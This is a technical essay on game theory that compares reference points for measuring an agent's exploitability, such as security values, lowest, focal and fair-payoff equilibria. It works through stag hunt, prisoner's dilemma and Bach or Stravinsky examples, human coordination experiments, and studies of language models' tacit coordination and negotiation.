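The equilibrium strategy and the security strategy differ because they satisfy different conditions. In the mixed equilibrium, the row player's probabilities have to leave the column player indifferent between the concerts, so they depend on the column player's payoffs. To secure 4/3, the row player needs the same expected payoff whichever concert the column player attends, so the probabilities depend on the row player's own payoffs.

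John Harsanyi called a game unprofitable when the players' equilibrium strategies pay them no more than their security strategies would. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, gives an example that is strategically equivalent to one in Aumann and Maschler's *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

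In the only equilibrium, the row player goes top three-quarters of the time, the column player mixes evenly, and their expected payoffs are 3 and 4. Their security values are the same, but to secure them the row player has to mix evenly and the column player has to go left a quarter of the time. Their equilibrium strategies guarantee only 2 and 3.

According to Ismail, Harsanyi argued in 1966 that players should use their security strategies in such games. Aumann and Maschler said they didn't know what to recommend, but that security strategies seemed preferable. The argument is that a player who follows the equilibrium takes a risk without expecting to earn more. But two cautious players are not best responding to each other. If the row player mixes evenly, the column player can earn 7 by always going left, and if the column player does that, the row player would rather always go top.

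People don't consistently play either the equilibrium strategy or the security strategy. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, studied two such games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither strategy accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game.

Two cautious players can sometimes do better than at equilibrium. In Tennenholtz's game with the payoff of 210, the row player's security strategy is to go bottom, and the column player's is to go left with probability 6/11. If both use these strategies, they average about 55.5 and 150, compared with 52 and 150 in the only equilibrium, so the row player's loss is about −3.5. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that in some games both players strictly gain from mutual caution, and that such games are not rare accidents if both players have at least two actions and one of them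 has at least three. In these games, two cautious agents have negative losses whichever equilibrium is the reference.

### Options that nobody would use

The lowest equilibrium payoff can change a lot when a game gains an option that sensible players would ignore. Ismail adds a move called "trick" to the game above. A player who uses it gets 0, and a partner who doesn't use it gets slightly less than 0. The original equilibrium still exists and pays 3 and 4, but both players using trick is now also an equilibrium, and it pays each of them 0. The security values fall to 0 too.

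The row player's reference payoff therefore falls from 3 to 0. An agent that mixes evenly between top and bottom still earns 3, because a best-responding partner goes left as before, but its loss changes from 0 to −3.

In the stag hunt where only the partner could burn down the forest, the extra option added no equilibrium. If both hunters could burn it down, both doing so would be an equilibrium, because neither could prevent the fire alone. The worst equilibrium would then give a reference payoff of −10. An agent that left the forest alone would get at least 0 against a best-responding partner, so its loss would be −10 or lower even if it hunted badly.

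Ismail's solution is to evaluate each combination of strategies by the worst payoff each player could get if the partner deviated only when the partner gained from it. He calls the result a maximin equilibrium. When both players use the original security strategies, neither would gain by switching to trick, so this evaluation still gives them 3 and 4.

### Ignoring equilibria that are worse for everyone

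Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a stricter version of the lowest equilibrium. Their compatibility requirement is that when a learning algorithm plays a copy of itself, its average payoff must come close to the player's lowest payoff among equilibria that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates. Their other two requirements are safety, which concerns the security value, and targeted optimality, which requires the algorithm's average payoff against a chosen class of opponents to approach that of a best response.

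The algorithm must meet each requirement with high probability, in a number of rounds that grows at most polynomially with the required precision and the size of the game. Powers and Shoham considered requiring only that the algorithm be a best response to itself, but two copies could meet that requirement while playing a poor equilibrium. They argue that it is reasonable to expect more because the designer controls both copies.

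In the stag hunt, the compatibility benchmark is 4 instead of 2, because both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium to the others. In Bach or Stravinsky, the benchmark excludes the mixed equilibrium and becomes 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. It keeps both pure equilibria because the players rank them differently.

The benchmarks of 2 and 1 come from different equilibria, though. The row player gets its lowest remaining payoff, 2, when both choose S, and the column player gets its lowest, 1, when both choose B. Suppose two copies both choose B in a third of rounds, both choose S in another third, and go to different concerts in the rest. They average 2 and 1, so they meet the requirement despite failing to coordinate a third of the time. If they used a shared fair coin to choose the concert, they would average 3 and 1.5.

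*A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) closes this gap by requiring the copies' joint payoffs to be Pareto-efficient among all outcomes of the game. Averages of 2 and 1 then fail this test. But the benchmark is no longer an equilibrium, and efficiency alone would allow one copy to cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma while the other always defects, which only the safety requirement prevents.

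*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) also compares payoffs with an equilibrium, but it uses the same equilibrium for both players. Two agents are compatible if, for some undominated equilibrium, each gets at least its equilibrium payoff minus a small margin. The copies above fail this test, because the column player gets 1 less than it would if both chose S, and the row player gets 2 less than it would if both chose B. An earlier version of the test, in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023), can be read as requiring only one of the players to reach its equilibrium payoff, and the copies pass on that reading.

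Both versions also require each agent to do nearly as well against any partner as a simple benchmark strategy would have done against the same moves. In the 2024 version, the benchmark is the best single action in hindsight. This is stricter than Powers and Shoham's safety requirement, because an agent can't just play its security strategy when it meets another learner.

Loftin and colleagues score an agent by its partner's payoff. Their "altruistic regret" is the partner's lowest undominated equilibrium payoff minus what the partner gets with the agent. They expect that outcomes with low regret for the partner will usually have low regret for the agent too. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception. The partner gets 1 in the only equilibrium of a single round, but 3 when it defects against an agent that always cooperates. The altruistic regret is then −2 per round, while the agent gets 0. A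 highly exploitable agent can therefore have low altruistic regret.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy, a measure from computer science, also uses a game's worst equilibrium, meaning the one with the lowest total payoff. It divides the highest total payoff of any outcome by the total payoff of that equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou began this line of work in 1999 by comparing equilibria with what an optimal central controller could achieve. Tennenholtz presents his comparison of security values with equilibrium payoffs as complementary to theirs.

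The table includes the game of chicken, with the payoffs that Powers and Shoham use. If one player dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 4 and the one who yields gets 1. If both yield, each gets 2, and if both dare, each gets 0.

| Game | Highest total | Lowest total at equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Row player's lowest equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
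| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4/3 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 5 | 8/3 | 1.875 | 1 |
| Top or bottom, with the −10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If a game's worst equilibrium is bad, the game scores worse on the price of anarchy, but an agent scores better on equilibrium-relative exploitability because it is compared with that equilibrium.

The two measures may also choose different equilibria. In chicken, the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff is the mixed one, which gives the row player 4/3. The row player gets only 1 in the equilibrium where it yields and its partner dares, although the total there is 5. Even when the price of anarchy is 1, a player can have an unavoidable loss. In the game with the −10, the only equilibrium has the highest possible total, but the row player's unavoidable loss is 1.

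### Is permanent defection perfectly robust?

Against the lowest equilibrium payoff of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects has a loss of 0 with both kinds of partner, while a reciprocal cooperator has a loss of 0.2 with an adversarial partner. An objection to this reference is that an agent that never cooperates gets a perfect score, slightly better than that of an agent that cooperates sensibly.

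The score accurately measures exploitation, but a loss of zero doesn't imply good play. With a best-responding partner, the reciprocal cooperator earns 2 and has a loss of −1, while the defector earns 1 and has a loss of 0. Counting negative losses as zero would hide that difference, which is a particular risk with the lowest equilibrium because so many agents beat it.

Ignoring Pareto-dominated equilibria doesn't necessarily make the benchmark stronger. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so no other equilibrium can dominate it. Powers and Shoham criticize earlier criteria because tit-for-tat gets 3 against itself in their version of the game, while the single-round equilibrium gives only 1. But DiGiovanni and Zell consider Powers and Shoham's benchmark too weak in the prisoner's dilemma as well, if it uses the equilibria of a single round.

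Using the equilibria of the repeated game instead barely changes the benchmark when each player is judged separately. With the running payoffs, patient players can sustain an equilibrium in which one always cooperates and the other defects in almost half of the rounds. The player who always cooperates averages just over 1, and the other almost 2.5. No other equilibrium is better for both, so this one counts as efficient. The roles can be reversed, so each player's benchmark is just over 1, and two players who always defect fall only slightly short of it.

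Loftin and colleagues require a single equilibrium for both players. If that requirement were applied to the repeated game, the defectors would show a loss. Each gets 1 less than under reciprocal cooperation, and against any other efficient equilibrium, one of them falls short by more than 1.

Measuring loss against the lowest equilibrium also fails to penalize agents that give in too easily. DiGiovanni and Zell describe an algorithm called Manipulator, which starts by proposing the joint strategy that gives its user the highest payoff while still giving the other player its security value. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that accepts this proposal gets about 1 and Manipulator gets about 2.5. The agent has no loss against its lowest equilibrium, even though Manipulator has taken all the gains from cooperation.

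Chicken has the same problem. An agent that always yields to a partner who always dares gets 1 in each round, which is both its security value and its lowest equilibrium payoff, so its measured loss is 0. Taking turns to dare would give each player an average of 2.5, so the agent's loss would be 1.5 if that were the reference. Powers and colleagues note that if a player knows its opponent is guaranteed to get at least the opponent's own security value, the player's best strategy is to dare every time.

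Powers and Shoham saw this happen in a tournament of learning algorithms and fixed strategies over a wide range of repeated games. Their algorithm earned the highest average payoff of any entrant against every opponent except itself. Against their algorithm, BullyMixed earned the most. BullyMixed commits to the fixed strategy that gives it the highest payoff when its opponent best responds. Their algorithm always yielded to it, so BullyMixed got the better outcome in games like chicken.

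## Taking the focal equilibrium

Measuring loss against the lowest-payoff equilibrium leaves out what players expect of each other, such as taking turns in repeated chicken. A focal equilibrium, or focal point, is one that players expect each other to pick because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Loss against a focal equilibrium measures how far an agent's payoff falls short of what a player in its position could reasonably have expected.

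### What makes an equilibrium stand out

Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. Both naming heads and both naming tails are equally good equilibria, but most people say heads. The payoffs don't favor heads, so the label must be what helps people match. Traditional game theory leaves out labels and uses only payoffs. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) point out in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that Schelling also considered focal points that come from the payoffs, from talking before the game and from precedent.

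In Bach or Stravinsky, if the two players went to the Stravinsky concert together last week, precedent favors S and the row player's reference payoff is 2. If instead their invitation calls the evening "Bach night", the label favors B and the reference payoff is 4. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't work out the focal equilibrium's payoff from the table alone.

This sensitivity to context can be an advantage. For example, if a partner has hunted stag in every earlier round, that history makes the stag equilibrium focal. An agent that still hunts hare then has a loss, which it would not have if the reference were the risk-dominant equilibrium.

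Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, use a salience function to score how much each equilibrium stands out to a player. The focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. If both players have the same function and there are no ties, they pick the same equilibrium. If B is more salient to one player and S to the other, the game has no single focal point. So whether a focal reference exists depends on the players as well as the game.

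### Symmetry between options and between players

Symmetry can rule out equilibria that players have no way of singling out. Suppose two players each choose one of three doors and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Two of the doors are red, look identical and give each player 10. The third is blue and gives each player 9. If both players go for a red door, each can only guess which one the other will choose, so they match half the time and expect 5 each. Both can identify the blue door, so by choosing it they get 9 each for certain. The reference payoff is therefore 10 under the highest-welfare equilibrium but 9 under the focal one.

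Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) generalize this argument in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*. They describe a frame, the way players see a game, by the symmetries it leaves in place, and require a focal point to respect those symmetries. Numbering the red doors would remove the symmetry between them, and then one of them could be focal.

The same reasoning applies to symmetry between players. Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, for all attainable payoffs (*a*, *b*), (*b*, *a*) is also attainable. Every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, which is a natural focal point because it doesn't require the players to agree on who gets the higher payoff.

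The symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky pays (3, 2) if both players choose B, (2, 3) if both choose S and nothing otherwise. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses its own favorite with probability 3/5 and expects 1.2. These payoffs are equal but low, since even the less favored player gets 2 at either pure equilibrium. If both players can see the same fair coin flip, they can use it to choose the concert and expect 2.5 each. This flip is optimal under every impartial welfare function.

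An asymmetric game may have neither a symmetric equilibrium nor a coin flip between equilibria that treats the players alike. In the running game, where the pure equilibria pay (4, 1) and (2, 2), a fair coin gives the players 3 and 1.5, and the payoffs are equal only if the coin always selects S. Fairness could reasonably mean giving each player the same chance of its favorite concert or giving each the same payoff, but the row player's reference is 3 under the first definition and 2 under the second. If both choosing S paid (3, 2) instead, no coin could equalize the payoffs.

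### How well people coordinate

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested Schelling's idea in *The Nature of Salience* (1994) by comparing people who simply picked an answer with people who tried to match a partner's answer. They made this comparison because people with the same favorites could match by accident. The two groups answered differently in some tasks, as Schelling had predicted, but not in most. Their companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (1994), focuses on games in which the equilibria differ only in how the strategies are labeled.

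Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran a larger comparison in Amsterdam and Nottingham in 2010, adding a group who guessed what another person had picked. Around 50 people took part, and there were 14 questions in each city. Aharon and colleagues report the results as a normalized coordination index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen people give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random answers score about 1, and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

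In Amsterdam, people scored 1.12 when picking, 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating. In Nottingham, they scored 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. So people who try to coordinate match more often than their personal tastes alone would lead them to. But on a five-option question, a score of 2.18 means that two people match only 44% of the time. A player who earns 1 for matching would lose an average of 0.56 against any of the matching equilibria.

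These games involve no conflict of interest, but Schelling also tried a version of heads or tails in which one player earned more if both chose heads and the other earned more if both chose tails. In this version, 16 of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other chose heads, which gives a random pair a 58% chance of matching.

Crawford and colleagues tested such conflicts more systematically. In one game, described in their web appendix, people imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student. Each would go to the Sears Tower or to the AT&T Building across the street. Each would get $100 if they went to the same building and nothing otherwise. In other versions, each would get $1 or $10 more for meeting at one of the buildings, and the two players preferred different ones.

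With equal payoffs, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so a random pair would match 82% of the time. With slightly unequal payoffs, only 60% of 99 people chose it. If the two roles chose it about equally often, a pair would match 52% of the time, barely above the 50% they would get by choosing at random. Measured against the equilibrium in which both choose the Sears Tower, the average loss rises from $18 to nearly $50.

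The small difference in payoffs made people less likely to aim for the focal point, the Sears Tower, even though going there was still the better choice. If 60% of partners go there, a player earns at least $60 on average by going there too, and at most $44 by going to the AT&T Building.

These choices were hypothetical, but Crawford and colleagues also ran games for real money. In one, two players each chose X or Y, and if they matched, they got $5 each in the equal version or $5 and $6 in the unequal version. Crawford and colleagues conclude that salient labels often produce coordination when payoffs are equal but lose much of their effect when payoffs are even slightly unequal. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that high stakes strengthened focal points in symmetric games but made no difference in asymmetric ones, so low stakes don't seem to explain why players fail to coordinate when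 payoffs are unequal.

Crawford and colleagues suggest that people may reason only a limited number of steps ahead, as in level-*k* models. For example, a player might assume that its partner will go to the building the partner prefers, and go there too. If both do this, each goes to the other's preferred building and they miss each other.

In a game with conflicting interests, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a salient label is enough to make an equilibrium focal. The choice of reference matters most in these games, because their equilibria give the player different payoffs.

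### Whether people and language models find the same points

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The table shows coordination indices for two families of models, averaged over questions. The "culture" prompt either told a model that it and its partner were both from the city in question or told it to choose as a person from there would.

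| City and instruction | People | Llama | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

The models match about as often as people do, or more often, but they barely improve when asked to coordinate, while people improve a lot. The models agree mostly because models from the same family give similar answers anyway. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers, people clearly outperformed them on the Nottingham questions, except when the task was simply to pick an answer.

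Giving GPT-oss, a family of models from OpenAI, more time to reason didn't help. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often ended its longer explanations with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option on the list. That rule works only if the partner sees the list in the same order.

The answers to one Nottingham question show that a group can coordinate well on a point that another group would miss. The options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. Models prompted to prefer the option that differed most from the rest mostly chose Ontario, the only Canadian option, and scored 2.86. A score of 2.88 implies that at least 57% of people chose Florida, so a model that chose Ontario would have failed to coordinate with most of them.

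Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People scored 4.33 by choosing money, while the models scored 2.71 and most often chose chocolate. People tended to choose 2000 from a list of years, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime.

Aharon and colleagues also mixed the answers of people and GPT-oss-120B. In the coordination task, the mixed group's index was lower than that of people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the gaps shrank to 0.09 and 0.49. The mixed group also contains pairs of people and pairs of models, so a person and a model probably match less often than pairs in the group overall.

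The main results come from open-weight models, the newest from 2025, and newer models may be closer to people. An evaluator still has to say whose focal point the reference is. If an agent will work with people from Nottingham, it makes sense to use what those people expect. An agent that interacts with other models needs a different reference, which may change with the models.

### A bargaining game with 32 equilibria

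Aharon and colleagues also used a game in which the players' interests conflict more. In the Bargaining Table, two players have squares on a nine-by-nine board with numbered disks scattered on it. Each player secretly assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the player they assigned it to gets its value; otherwise both lose 20% of its value.

Any division on which the players agree is an equilibrium, because a player who changes the assignment of a disk only creates a disagreement. One example board has five disks worth 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, so there are 32 such equilibria. The payoffs sum to 12 in every one, so we can't choose between them by total payoff. The blue player's share can be any whole number from 0 to 12, and even requiring an equal split leaves six equilibria.

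The position of the disks can create a focal point that picks out a reference equilibrium when payoffs alone can't. If each disk goes to the nearest player, each player gets 6 and only one equilibrium remains.

The human data came from 93 university students. The table shows total payoffs over ten boards when different players took the first role against them.

| First player | First player's total | Students' total |
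|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Gives each disk to the nearest player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| Claims every disk | 37.5 | −11.1 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 |

GPT-oss did better than the students and almost as well as the rule of giving each disk to the nearest player. Larger models also did better. GPT-oss-120B's human partners averaged 32.0, compared with 18.8 for the 20B version's partners. The two models' own payoffs were almost the same.

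The player who claimed every disk had the highest payoff, and so the smallest loss against any reference, including the focal one. The students' total was negative as a result. If two such players meet, each gets −20.8. An agent can therefore do better than the focal equilibrium by ignoring it, as long as its partners give way. Calculating the partner's loss as well would reveal this, as it would with the highest-welfare reference.

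### Subtracting a "fair" payoff

Some researchers use a fair outcome as the reference without calling it a focal point. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, train small language models with a reward that subtracts penalties for exploitability, collusion and harm to others from the model's payoff. They define exploitability as

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{o \in \mathcal{E}} \left[u(o, \pi) - u_{\text{fair}}\right]$$

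Here $\pi$ is the agent's strategy, $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of adversarial partners, and $u(o,\pi)$ is what partner $o$ earns against the agent. The fair payoff $u_{\text{fair}}$ is the mutual-cooperation payoff in a prisoner's dilemma and an equal split in a negotiation.

This formula measures the partner's gain, while equilibrium-relative exploitability measures the agent's loss. The two are equal in a zero-sum game but can be very different in other games. The results use a third measure, which Arumugam and colleagues describe as the additional payoff that adversarial partners earn over the agent. This appears to be the partner's payoff minus the agent's, without reference to a fair payoff.

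Their prisoner's dilemma lasts eight rounds. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. The table shows average payoffs per round against a partner that always defects. The tit-for-tat agent cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move.

| Agent | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Partner's payoff minus 3 | Partner's lead over agent | Agent's loss against 3 |
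|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.875 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.625 | 2.125 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Arumugam and colleagues report that training reduced the exploitability of Qwen 3.5-4B from 5.000 to 1.250. The formula with the fair payoff can't produce 5.000, because a partner can earn at most 2 more than the fair payoff. If the figures are instead the partner's lead over the model, 5.000 means that the model cooperated in every round while its partner defected, and 1.250 means that this happened in about two rounds out of eight. That is a substantial improvement, but the model's loss against an always-defecting partner would have fallen only from 3 to about 2.25.

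Even 5.000 is hard to explain if the test included both of the adversarial partners in the appendix. One always defects, but the other's name suggests that it alternates between cooperating and defecting. No agent can fall 5 behind per round on average against a partner that alternates.

The fair payoff of 3 isn't an equilibrium payoff in this game if both players know that it lasts eight rounds, because cooperation then unravels and the only equilibrium payoff is 1. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this but choose tit-for-tat as their cooperative benchmark because of how people and language models behave in practice. Their benchmark is a defensible focal standard, but it isn't a reference equilibrium. An agent that always defects against an always-defecting partner has a loss of 2 relative to this benchmark, but 0 relative to the equilibrium.

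The equal split is an equilibrium in their simpler negotiation game, where two players demand shares of a pie of 10 and get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. Any two demands that add up to exactly 10 are an equilibrium, and 5 each is the obvious focal point. But the choice between measuring the partner's lead and the agent's loss matters even more here, because the two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Against a partner that always demands 7, an agent that demands 3 gets 3, so the partner's lead is 4 and the agent's loss against the equal split is 2. An agent that holds out for 5 gets nothing, and neither does the partner, so the partner's lead is 0 and the agent's loss is 5.

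Qwen's exploitability in this game fell from 1.50 to 0.00. The adversarial partners always demand 7 or 8, so they lead in every deal they make. If the score is the partner's lead, the trained model can score 0.00 only if it never reaches a deal with them. The same is true of the untrained Gemma 4, which also scores 0.00. Arumugam and colleagues say Gemma 4 gets this score because it matches its partner's demand, for example by demanding 3 when the partner demands 7, but that would give the partner a lead of 4.

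In the more complex negotiation game, the players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. Gemma's exploitability was 0.06 before training, 6.03 after fine-tuning on examples of play and 0.14 after training with the penalties. The 6.03 isn't comparable to Qwen's 5.000 in the dilemma. There are one to four items of each type, and a player's values for one of each add up to 10, so the whole pool is worth between 10 and 40 to a player.

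One of the adversarial partners demands every item, so Gemma gets nothing whether it concedes or refuses to make a deal. Another demands all of the two types it values most, so a model that concedes can still get some of the third. The fine-tuned model's concessions therefore gave a lot to its partners but probably reduced its own payoff little or not at all. The drop from 6.03 to 0.14 mostly shows that the adversaries stopped gaining.

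There is a good argument for measuring that, however. A partner that profits from extreme demands will keep making them, and refusing them removes the incentive. If the partner best responds, an agent that always demands 5 gets 5. But the partners in these tests play fixed strategies, so refusing doesn't change their behavior.

The paper also reports inconsistent results for Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma. The results table gives an exploitability of 0.703 before training, 0.828 after fine-tuning and 0.703 after training with the penalties, with a positive overall safety score at each stage. The text and the table's caption give 0.625 at all three stages and say that fine-tuning improved the safety score from −0.297 to −0.048. The table is probably right, because putting its exploitability figures into the training objective almost reproduces its safety scores. Another part of the appendix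 gives a base exploitability of about 0.33.

It is also unclear how much the penalties contributed. The printed algorithm subtracts the same penalty from every game in a training group and then compares each game with the group's average, so the penalty cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues write that they avoid this problem by calculating the exploitability penalty separately for each game, but the printed algorithm doesn't do this.

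### An agent's own self-play payoff

When an agent has trained against copies of itself, the outcome they settled on is a kind of private focal point. MacQueen and Wright's vulnerability measure uses the agent's payoff from that outcome as the reference. The evaluator doesn't have to find the game's equilibria or choose between them, which makes the measure practical in large games. The agent has also achieved this payoff with a cooperative partner.

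Each agent then sets its own standard, and these standards may be incompatible, as they were when Stastny and colleagues' agents punished partners trained on a different welfare function. Suppose a row player in Bach or Stravinsky has learned in self-play to expect both players to choose B, and a column player has learned to expect both to choose S. The row player's reference payoff is 4 and the column player's is 2. These add up to 6, but no outcome pays more than 5 in total, so at least one player has a positive loss in every outcome. Both could claim to have been exploited, although each has only met a partner with a different idea of the obvious outcome.

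If the row player expects both to choose S and the column player expects both to choose B, their reference payoffs are 2 and 1, respectively. These equal Powers and Shoham's benchmarks, which the players can reach even if they often fail to coordinate.

The private standard may also depend on chance differences in training, as it did for the LOLA agents that settled on different concerts. A language model that always chooses the first option would match its copies every time if they all saw the same list, but it would fail to match a partner that saw the options in another order.

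Developers could turn private standards into a shared one by agreeing on a welfare function before deployment, which Stastny and colleagues describe as the best case. If one developer just announced a standard, the result would be less neutral. Suppose the row player's developer announced that its agent always chooses B, and the column player's developer believed it. The column player's best response would also be B, so the row player's standard would become the focal point, with payoffs of 4 for the row player and 1 for the column player.

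## The same agents scored against each reference

If a developer's announcement changes the focal point, the agent's loss also changes, even though the agent plays as before. Scoring the same agents against all four references shows how much of a loss comes from the reference and how much from the agent.

The losses below are calculated from the running games, not measured. The focal equilibrium depends on context, so we assume that the players in the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma have a history of cooperating, and that the pair in Bach or Stravinsky heard Stravinsky last week. We call an agent robust if its loss is zero or less, and exploited if its loss is positive. These labels are crude and mislead in some cells of each table.

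### Stag hunt

The table covers the agent that always hunts hare, the agent that always hunts stag, and a new one that chooses between hare and stag by tossing a fair coin. Both kinds of partner hunt hare against the new agent, so it earns 1 with either. The numbers in the column headings are the reference payoffs.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Highest welfare (4) | Risk-dominant (2) | Lowest (2) | Focal (4) |
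|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hare | Adversarial | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| | Best-responding | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always stag | Adversarial | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Best-responding | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Even mix | Adversarial | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| | Best-responding | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The hare hunter is robust against two references and exploited against the other two. With an adversarial partner, "exploited" doesn't reflect that the whole loss is unavoidable. With a best-responding partner, "robust" doesn't reflect that the agent could have had 4 by hunting stag, and "exploited" doesn't reflect that its partner missed out too.

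The stag hunter's label depends only on the partner. An adversarial partner exploits it under all four references, but the score does not include the partner's own loss from hunting hare, which gives it 3 instead of the 4 it would get for hunting stag. A partner who doubted that the agent would hunt stag would also hunt hare, and the agent's score would be the same.

The even mix is exploited in every cell. It guarantees more than hunting stag does, but it earns the least of the three from a best-responding partner, because it hunts stag too rarely to make hunting stag the partner's best response.

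### Repeated prisoner's dilemma

Reciprocal cooperation is the highest-welfare and risk-dominant equilibrium here, and we assume it is also focal. Each of the three agents in the table does worst against a partner that always defects. Tit-for-tat and reciprocal cooperation both average 0.8 against that partner. A best-responding partner cooperates with tit-for-tat because it gets 2 by cooperating, compared with 1.4 by always defecting and about 1.67 by alternating.

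| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Highest welfare (2) | Risk-dominant (2) | Lowest (1) | Focal (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | Adversarial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Best-responding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Adversarial | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| | Best-responding | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Unconditional cooperation | Adversarial | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
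| | Best-responding | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Permanent defection counts as robust only when the reference is the lowest equilibrium. Under the other three references its label is "exploited", which suggests that someone took advantage of it, but its partner also gets only 1.

An adversarial partner exploits tit-for-tat under every reference, though tit-for-tat's loss ranges from 0.2 to 1.2. Whether the partner profits also depends on the reference. Its average payoff of 1.4 is 0.4 more than it would get under permanent defection and 0.6 less than under reciprocal cooperation. The same match therefore counts as exploitation when the reference is permanent defection and as failed cooperation when it is reciprocal cooperation.

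For unconditional cooperation the label is fair in every cell. Its partner gets 3 a round, more than any equilibrium of the game pays.

### Bach or Stravinsky

Here the measured agent is the row player, who prefers B. The highest-welfare column uses B, which has the highest sum of payoffs. Risk dominance gives a tie, so the risk-dominance column uses the mixed equilibrium that Harsanyi and Selten's adjustment steps lead to. This is also the lowest equilibrium.

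The third agent in the table yields, going to whichever concert its partner has committed to, which here is S.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Highest welfare (4) | Risk-dominant (4/3) | Lowest (4/3) | Focal (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on B | Adversarial | 0 | 4 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| | Best-responding | 4 | 0 | −8/3 | −8/3 | −2 |
| Insists on S | Adversarial | 0 | 4 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
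| | Best-responding | 2 | 2 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Yields | Insists on S | 2 | 2 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |

The yielding agent counts as exploited under the first reference and robust under the others. The first label is partly justified, since the partner gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get at the B concert. But if the partner was going to the Stravinsky concert anyway, the agent would have earned nothing by insisting on B. Calling the agent robust, however, ignores the incentive it gives partners like BullyMixed to insist every time.

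The last two rows are identical, so the score can't tell an agent that gave in from one that chose S unprompted.

Insisting on B scores at least as well as insisting on S in every column, with either kind of partner. A developer who trained the row player to minimise this loss might well end up with an agent that insists on B. By the same reasoning, the column player's developer would end up with an agent that insists on S, and the two agents would then get 0 each.

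### A reversed ranking

Changing the reference can reverse a ranking when the evaluator divides each loss by the reference payoff before averaging over games.

Suppose two agents play both the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma with adversarial partners. Agent X always hunts hare and cooperates unconditionally, so it earns 2 and 0. Agent Y tosses a fair coin in the stag hunt and plays tit-for-tat in the dilemma, so it earns 1 and 0.8. X's average loss is 0.1 lower than Y's under any pair of references, because X earns 1 more in the stag hunt and 0.8 less in the dilemma.

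| References | Stag hunt | Dilemma | Average loss, X | Average loss, Y | Average divided loss, X | Average divided loss, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-dominant | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Highest welfare | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Focal | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
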